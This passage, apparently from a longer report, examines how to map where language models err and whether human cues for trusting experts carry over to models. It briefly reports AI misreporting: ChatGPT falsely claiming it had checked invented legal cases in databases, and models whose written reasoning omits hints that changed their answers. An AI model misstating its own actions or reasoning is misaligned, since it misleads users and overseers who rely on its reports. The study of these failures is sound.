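A second model can reveal some of the errors that repetition misses. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every attempt, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of both the model that answered and a second model that read the answer. For repeated errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. However, the probes must be trained on answers already marked against a key.

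### How many questions a map needs

Suppose a hospital wants to show that a model's error rate on questions about drug doses is below 1%. It asks n questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

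If a model answers 300 questions in one area without error, the upper limit on its error rate there is about 1%. Covering 50 areas to the same standard would take 15,000 questions, each with an answer that somebody has checked. Spreading 300 questions over the 50 areas would leave only six for each, and six right answers out of six are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

In practice, the hospital would probably need more than 15,000 questions. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the hospital's limit, would answer 300 questions without an error only 22% of the time. If it made one error, the hospital would need about 470 questions in that area, instead of 300, to reach the same conclusion. The 95% confidence also applies to each area separately. If the true error rate were 1% everywhere, the model would answer all 300 questions correctly in about two or three of the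 50 areas by luck. To be 95% confident about all 50 areas together, the hospital would need about 690 correct answers in a row in each, or roughly 34,500 in total.

The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample from the area and that errors occur independently. Three hundred rewordings of one question about aspirin would show very little about other drugs. The calculation also assumes that the area being evaluated is sensibly chosen. A hospital that groups children's doses with adults' may get a reassuring figure that is wrong for children.

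Showing that a model is unreliable in an area takes far fewer questions than showing that it is reliable. If a model gets five of the first ten dates of minor treaties wrong, its answers on that subject need checking, and asking 290 more questions is unnecessary to establish this. A map based on few questions will therefore be much more useful for identifying areas to avoid than for confirming that areas are safe.

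### Patterns that appear by chance

Anyone who looks at enough groups will find some with a high error rate by chance. If a tester examines 40 groups that don't really differ, using a 5% significance level, about two will look like failure areas. EvalTree tests many groups without correcting for this, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for it when choosing the threshold.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a stricter procedure. The testers list in advance the features that might be linked to errors, such as "the question is long", and divide their questions into two halves. In the first half, they compare the error rate with and without each feature. They then shuffle the labels at random, so that "long" attaches to arbitrary questions, to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. If a feature's real difference stands out from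 the shuffled ones, it must appear again in the second half and be at least ten percentage points.

They first tried this on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when the answer took a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise, and the procedure confirmed that pattern. On samples from two public benchmarks, a slice discovery program found groups of questions with high error rates, but the stricter procedure confirmed none of the patterns it tested.

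Checking the selected patterns on the second half of the questions removes many false findings. In simulations based on one of the benchmarks, with no real patterns present, the first stage selected at least one pattern in 23% of runs. After the check, at least one remained in 8.5% of runs. With standard statistical corrections and the same check, the figure was 1.4%, so the shuffled labels had no clear advantage over those corrections.

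The procedure's caution also makes it miss real differences. With samples of 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than a tenth of the time, and it caught about 80% of real patterns only when the difference was 36 points or more. An audit of this size that finds no failure area is therefore weak evidence that none exists. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites a finding by Kotawala that many comparisons between models on public leaderboards also use too few questions.

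### When a map goes out of date

If a model saw the test questions and their answers during training, it will do better on the test than on similar questions that users ask, and the map will show it as reliable in areas where it is not. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for this by checking whether scores on a benchmark rise after its release by more than results on another benchmark would predict. One of Zhou and colleagues' scales rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a common puzzle without being able to solve a new one. The surest remedy is to write new questions and keep them private, but that adds to the work of making a map that already needs thousands of questions.

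A new version of a model may fail in different areas, which can make a good map wrong. Gemma 4 corrected most of its predecessor's confident errors, so users of the older model's map would have checked many answers that no longer needed checking. Retesting only the old failures would miss areas that used to be safe and no longer are. Predictors such as the one trained on eight models' answers can help, since it worked on models outside its training data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) tests how well a program can forecast a new model's results from a small number of its answers, and scores the forecasts only on questions whose results the program never receives. Such forecasts can show testers where to look first, but they can't replace 300 clean answers about drug doses, because the new version may have changed in that area.

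Users may also ask different questions from the testers. If the only difference is that they ask about some areas more often, we can correct the average by giving those areas more weight. Reweighting doesn't help if they ask about something the test left out, or ask in a different way. The fall in AUROC from 0.839 to 0.747 on new benchmarks gives some idea of how much this matters, as does the study in which members of the public left out medical details that the written cases had included. A company can reduce the problem by drawing its test questions from its own users' records, although someone must then work out the right answers.

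### Mapping self-reports

Most of these methods work only for self-reports that researchers can check, because the researchers must know which outputs are correct. A model's predictions of its own short answers suit these methods best, because researchers could run the thousands of trials that a map requires, sort the predictions by type, and train another model to forecast which will be wrong. They could do the same with a model's reports of preferences it learned in training, or of concepts that researchers planted in its activations, though a map of planted concepts may not apply to states that arise in ordinary use.

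Demand ratings help less than we might expect. One of Zhou and colleagues' scales rates how much a task requires the ability to tell what one knows from what one doesn't. A high score on it would not show that the model describes its own reasoning accurately.

Explanations are harder to mark as right or wrong, but researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the reasons it gives. If a model advises against a drug because of a patient's kidney disease, they can remove the disease from the question and see whether the advice changes. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) has a second model alter either the question or one step of the written reasoning. It compares only alterations of the same strength, because a drastic change would probably affect the answer regardless of the explanation. Repeating such tests across many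 kinds of question could show where a model's explanations are least dependable.

For reports of moods and experiences, the only checks left are rewording the question and repeating it, and these can count against a report but not confirm it. If a model says it is content in one wording and distressed in another, at least one of the reports is unreliable, or the question has changed the state. If it gives the same report every time, it may have learned to do so. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that grade other models' work, whose verdicts can be consistent but wrong. An expert can eventually supply the right verdict on that work, but nobody can yet do the same for a model that always denies having feelings.

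## Do the ways people judge human informants work for models?

A hospital can test a model on thousands of questions about drug doses, but most people who consult one will never test it on more than a handful. They decide whether to believe it using habits they learned from dealing with other people. Among people, someone who solves hard problems can presumably solve easy ones, and someone who knows a lot of chemistry probably knows some biology. Fluent, confident speakers tend to know their subject. Qualifications and a good record are signs of expertise, and people choose their words carefully when they have a reputation to lose.

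These habits work because of how people's abilities and motives are related. A model's abilities may be related differently, so researchers have tested whether several of the habits work for models.

### How a non-expert judges an expert

In a 2001 paper, Goldman asked how someone who knows nothing about a subject can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, how qualified people rate them (including through degrees and licences), whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before. He thought an expert's record might be the most useful. A layperson who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

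In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examines five similar methods that people use to judge claims they read online. People ask whether the source is an authority, whether it writes as an expert would, whether the claim is plausible, whether the source is right about things they already know, and whether other sources agree. Magnus argues that none of these methods works for chatbots, except that readers can still reject absurd claims as implausible. Some of his arguments apply to current chatbots better than others do, since the paper's main examples come from versions of ChatGPT available in 2023.

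### Fluency and confidence

Among people, sounding like a physicist is some evidence of knowing physics, because most people pick up the language of physics while learning the subject. Magnus points out that this connection doesn't hold for chatbots, because training can make them fluent without making them accurate.

Readers don't seem to allow for this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and called the difference the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and models can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers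 more accurate.

Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. The models therefore had some useful information about their own errors that their usual explanations didn't convey. Developers could make a model's tone a better guide to its accuracy by training it to sound unsure when its internal confidence is low. But users would still get no warning of errors made with high internal confidence.

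Poor writing may still be a useful warning. If a model writes clumsily in Yoruba, it was probably trained on little Yoruba text and may have learned few facts from it.

### Authority and qualifications

Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority, because it has a model of how people talk but no independent connection to what they talk about. Researchers found that a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello had developed an internal picture of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's picture of the game would be mixed with the rest of its training text, including Shakespeare's *Othello*, and that any of this could cause errors. In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of doing.

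This is a good reason to distrust citations from a chatbot that can't look them up, but it doesn't rule out a chatbot being an authority. A printed railway timetable has no model of the world either, and passengers treat it as an authority because the railway company vouches for it. A chatbot that finds a judgment in a legal database and links to it can have some of the database's authority, though the reader still has to check that the case supports the claim.

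Passing a professional exam is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person. A medical licensing exam covers only a small part of what a doctor does. It works for people because those who can answer its questions can usually learn the rest, such as noticing that a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence. Models often lack the other abilities that people with good results usually have. When given written medical cases, for example, models named a relevant condition in most of them but often chose the wrong course of action.

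*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, correctly answered 71% of a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam but only 23% of a set of mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. It would be very unusual for a person to get those results. The medical questions may have been easier for the model because similar text appeared in its training data, but a patient who saw only the medical score could not know this. A model's exam score is good evidence of how well it will answer similar questions, but much weaker evidence of how well it will do the job the exam is for.

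### Checking a source on what you already know

Suppose you know a fair amount about the French Revolution and want to learn about one of its minor figures. You might test a historian on the parts you know and, if the answers are right, believe the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though it has nothing to do with stated confidence. This is reasonable with a person because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours did.

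Magnus shows how this can go wrong, using the example of the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. When asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT said it had no information. But if Magnus first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, it answered well and then described the thesis. In one conversation it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the name includes Rudner and Douglas.

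Another possible reason this check fails is that what a user already knows about a subject is likely to be what many people have written about, and models recall such facts best. The model may therefore become unreliable near the point where the user's own knowledge ends. A test on familiar facts will tend to overstate how reliable the model is on the unfamiliar ones that the user wants to learn.

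Track records also go out of date faster for models than for people. As Magnus notes, engineers may change a chatbot between one conversation and the next. A doctor who gave good advice in March will probably give good advice in April, but by then a chatbot may be running a different model under the same name.

A track record can still be excellent evidence if it covers questions like the one being asked. A user who has checked 50 of a model's dates for minor treaties has some evidence about whether its next such date will be right, provided that the company hasn't replaced the model.

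### From one subject to another

People generalise from one ability to another. In an example from MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, someone whose friend is fussy about grammar expects the friend to be good at constructing sentences too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain why this matters for choosing a model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Users realise this and ask it only arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users who see it succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, it gets only two-thirds of their questions right, even though it can do everything the first model can.

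To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate, so they weren't treating every answer as evidence about every other question. People seemed to revise their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

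The researchers then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict these revisions, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight models. If people think a model has probability b of being right, it scores as follows:

> right answer: b
>
> wrong answer: α(1 − b)

The total is divided by the highest possible total, so it falls between 0 and 1. The weight α reflects how serious errors are. A user with weight α gives the model a question only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

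| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the lowest threshold and the worst at the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

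The difference at the highest threshold is very small, though, and it depends on BERT's predictions of what people would expect, for only 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make its errors any easier to foresee. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean that people would have given both models' wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right.

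Some of the failures are surprising. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out who was playing where in a story about a football match, then failed on an almost identical story. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second one right.

### Do people expect too much consistency?

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, in sets of 12. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy in each topic to that of real people.

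Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions per set, compared with 0.8 for another person. Those who saw the real scores after every set still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people, even after 16 sets. They also expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely related than a person's, although the real relationships were similar, so they underestimated how much an AI's scores varied between its best and worst topics.

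The experiment shows that people expect more consistency from an AI than from a person, but it doesn't show that this expectation is wrong. The researchers chose a system separately for each topic to match human scores, so the "AI" could be several models that together have a human pattern of strengths. A single model's abilities might be more closely related.

There is good evidence that a language model's abilities on different tests are related to some extent. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the scores fitted a general factor of ability, similar to the one psychologists find in people's test results. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor.

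A general factor helps a user choose between models, because a model that is much better than another at mathematics is probably better at law too. But a general factor doesn't show that a model that is good at mathematics is good at law. Suppose one model gets 90% in mathematics and 60% in law, while another gets 50% and 20%. The first model is better at both, as a general factor would predict, but it still gets 40% of the legal questions wrong.

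The factor is also less useful for choosing among the best models, because their general ability varies much less than it does across a sample of 591 models of all sizes. In 2025, different leading models ranked first in law, business and health on the AA-Omniscience benchmark.

### Hard questions and easy ones

If a student can solve the last problem on an exam, the teacher expects them to have solved the first. Applying this rule to models assumes that models and people find the same things hard. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux found that people do project human ideas of difficulty onto language models.

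Li and colleagues tested the assumption by giving 21 models questions from four exams whose difficulty for real students was already known. The table shows how often models succeeded where people struggled, and the reverse.

| Exam | Hardest third for people: over 90% of models right | Easiest third for people: fewer than half of models right |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 70.4% | 0.0% |
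| Cambridge English reading | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The table shows that many questions people find hard are easy for models, so a hard question is not necessarily one to keep away from a model. But on these exams, there were almost no questions that people found easy and most models got wrong. This supports the teacher's rule, although it doesn't guarantee any one model's answer, since a question that 11 of the 21 models got right would not count as a failure in the last column.

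*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, November 2026), a set of Dutch word puzzles, gives similar results for a much newer model. Each puzzle has three clues to one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession point to *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch for "lawyer". Van Noord and Voors collected three human answers to each of 200 puzzles and compared them with the answers of many models.

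| Human answers that were right | Puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 72.5% | 21.3% |
| One | 47 | 90.4% | 33.3% |
| Two | 53 | 93.4% | 41.5% |
| All three | 57 | 95.3% | 55.8% |

Both models did better on puzzles that more people solved, but the level of difficulty was very different for people and models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles that all three people missed, while Gemma failed on 44% of those that all three solved. Someone who finds a puzzle easy can't infer that it will be easy for a model without knowing how good that model is at such puzzles.

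The rule does much worse in the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, where players list all the words they can make from seven letters, always including the central one. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared models with 10,000 human players on each of 58 puzzles. Models were somewhat more likely to miss the words that people missed, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But they also missed some words that people found easy. People found "data" 91% of the time, while the models found it only 6% of the time. The results for "loll" and "acai" were similar.

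Thirty of the 39 model configurations were versions of Qwen3, a family of fairly small open models, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models. But the other nine configurations also usually missed "data". Even if Qwen3 never found it, they found it only about 27% of the time (0.062 × 39 / 9). Leaving a word off a list is also different from giving a wrong answer. These models could surely have spelled or defined "data", but they didn't produce it when searching for words by their letters. Tuck and Verma suggest that models rely too much on which letter patterns are common, though they haven't tested this explanation.

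These results suggest that a model's success on harder questions is fair evidence that it will succeed on easier ones of the same kind. It is poor evidence about other kinds of questions, since GPT-6 Astra was skilled at research physics but still guessed at facts it couldn't recall.

### Predicting what a model would choose

People also use themselves as a guide to what others will do. To test whether they do the same with AI, He and colleagues asked 300 people in January 2025 to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and the researchers compared these predictions with GPT-4o's choices.

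| | People's own choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 50% chance of winning 2.5 times the bet, out of 200 | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average tended to predict that the AI would give away about three and a half more. People with more experience of AI didn't make better predictions.

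In a later experiment, people projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. The habit may therefore be the same in both cases. It works better for predicting people because they choose much as we do.

The experiment shows a danger in asking a model to make decisions for people. Someone who assumes that a model shares their attitude to risk may let it invest their savings without telling it what that attitude is. The experiment doesn't show that people misjudge how accurate a model is, because the choices in it have no right answers. GPT-4o had to choose without reasoning first, and newer models may choose differently, but people could keep projecting their own preferences onto models however good the models become.

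### Agreement and reputation

When several experts agree, we have more reason to believe them, unless they all got the claim from the same place. Goldman made this point about a guru whose followers repeat whatever he says. Tan and colleagues found that a second model from another family rarely shared the first one's persistent errors, so checking with a different developer's model can reveal many errors. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, which seems too pessimistic given this finding. Still, the models may have learned from much of the same text, so a second model's opinion is less independent than that of a person who has examined the evidence.

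Reputation works differently for models than for people. A doctor who gives bad advice may lose patients or a licence, and knowing this makes her more careful. A model has no career to protect, but the company that sells it could lose customers, which gives the company a reason to make the model more accurate, especially on subjects where errors are common and embarrassing. Magnus doubts that AI companies would have any interest in fixing the problem. But since he wrote, Google's leading models have become much less likely to guess when they don't have the answer.

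But a company's concern for its reputation protects users from some mistakes more than others. Magnus notes that when a chatbot stops giving a terrible answer that became famous, the company may have improved the model in general or only patched that answer. A mistake about an obscure treaty will probably never become famous, so the company has little reason to look for it. But a local historian who gets the same treaty wrong may lose the respect of everyone they know.

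### Asking people to explain themselves

People are less reliable than most of us assume when they explain why they did something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgements, and instead explain themselves using general ideas about why people do things. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered.

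*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews this research and its critics. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any one person could observe. Later experiments on "choice blindness" addressed this objection by recording each person's choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many people didn't notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Their explanations used much the same language as explanations of real choices.

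A 2021 study found that people's reports in such experiments depend on both their memory of the decision and what the experimenter shows them. Misleading feedback influenced the reports more when the internal evidence was weak. Claude also relied on misleading evidence when it mistakenly reported that it had meant to say "bread", but researchers had planted that evidence inside the model.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reporting thoughts from explaining them. People can often report what they were attending to during a task, such as the numbers they were adding in their heads. Explaining why they reached a decision requires further inference, which can go wrong. A 2011 review of 94 studies found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately people did a task, but asking them to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance.

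Thinking aloud is useful evidence of how a person solves a problem only if the words report what the person is using to solve it. A model's written reasoning resembles thinking aloud because it comes before the answer, but it may not report what the model is using. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or added errors to it, and often got the same answer. In others, a misleading hint changed the answer, but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Reasoning can still help, since the share of Dutch puzzles that GPT-5.6 Sol solved fell by 18.9 percentage points without it. But this doesn't show that the written steps accurately record how the model found the word.

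The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, arguing that people are often wrong even about their current experience. For example, many people believe they see most of a scene in clear detail, but they can see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. People also make up explanations, as defenders of models sometimes reply when someone doubts a model's self-reports. This is a good reason to be more careful with people's explanations, but it gives us no reason to believe a model's.

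We also have support for people's reports that we lack for a model's. When a friend says their tooth hurts, we have reason to believe them because we have similar teeth and nerves and can see them avoiding cold drinks.

### Which assumptions survive

| Assumption about people | Does it hold for models? |
|---|---|
| Success on hard questions implies success on easier ones | Partly, for questions of the same kind |
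| Skill extends to related subjects | Needs changing: general ability helps in comparing models, but each subject needs its own test |
| A good record marks an expert | Survives if the record covers the same model and similar questions, including obscure ones |
| Agreement between sources is a good sign | Survives if the sources are independent, which repeated answers from one model are not |
| Qualifications mark an expert | Needs changing: an exam result is evidence about similar exam questions |
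| A reputation to lose makes a speaker careful | Needs changing: the reputation is the company's, and protects best against errors that people notice |
| Fluency and confidence are signs of knowledge | Fails for fluency, and for confidence unless someone has tested it |
| Others will choose roughly as I would | Fails unless someone has compared the model's choices with people's |
| People can usually say why they did something | Doubtful even for people, and fails for a model's explanation taken on its own |
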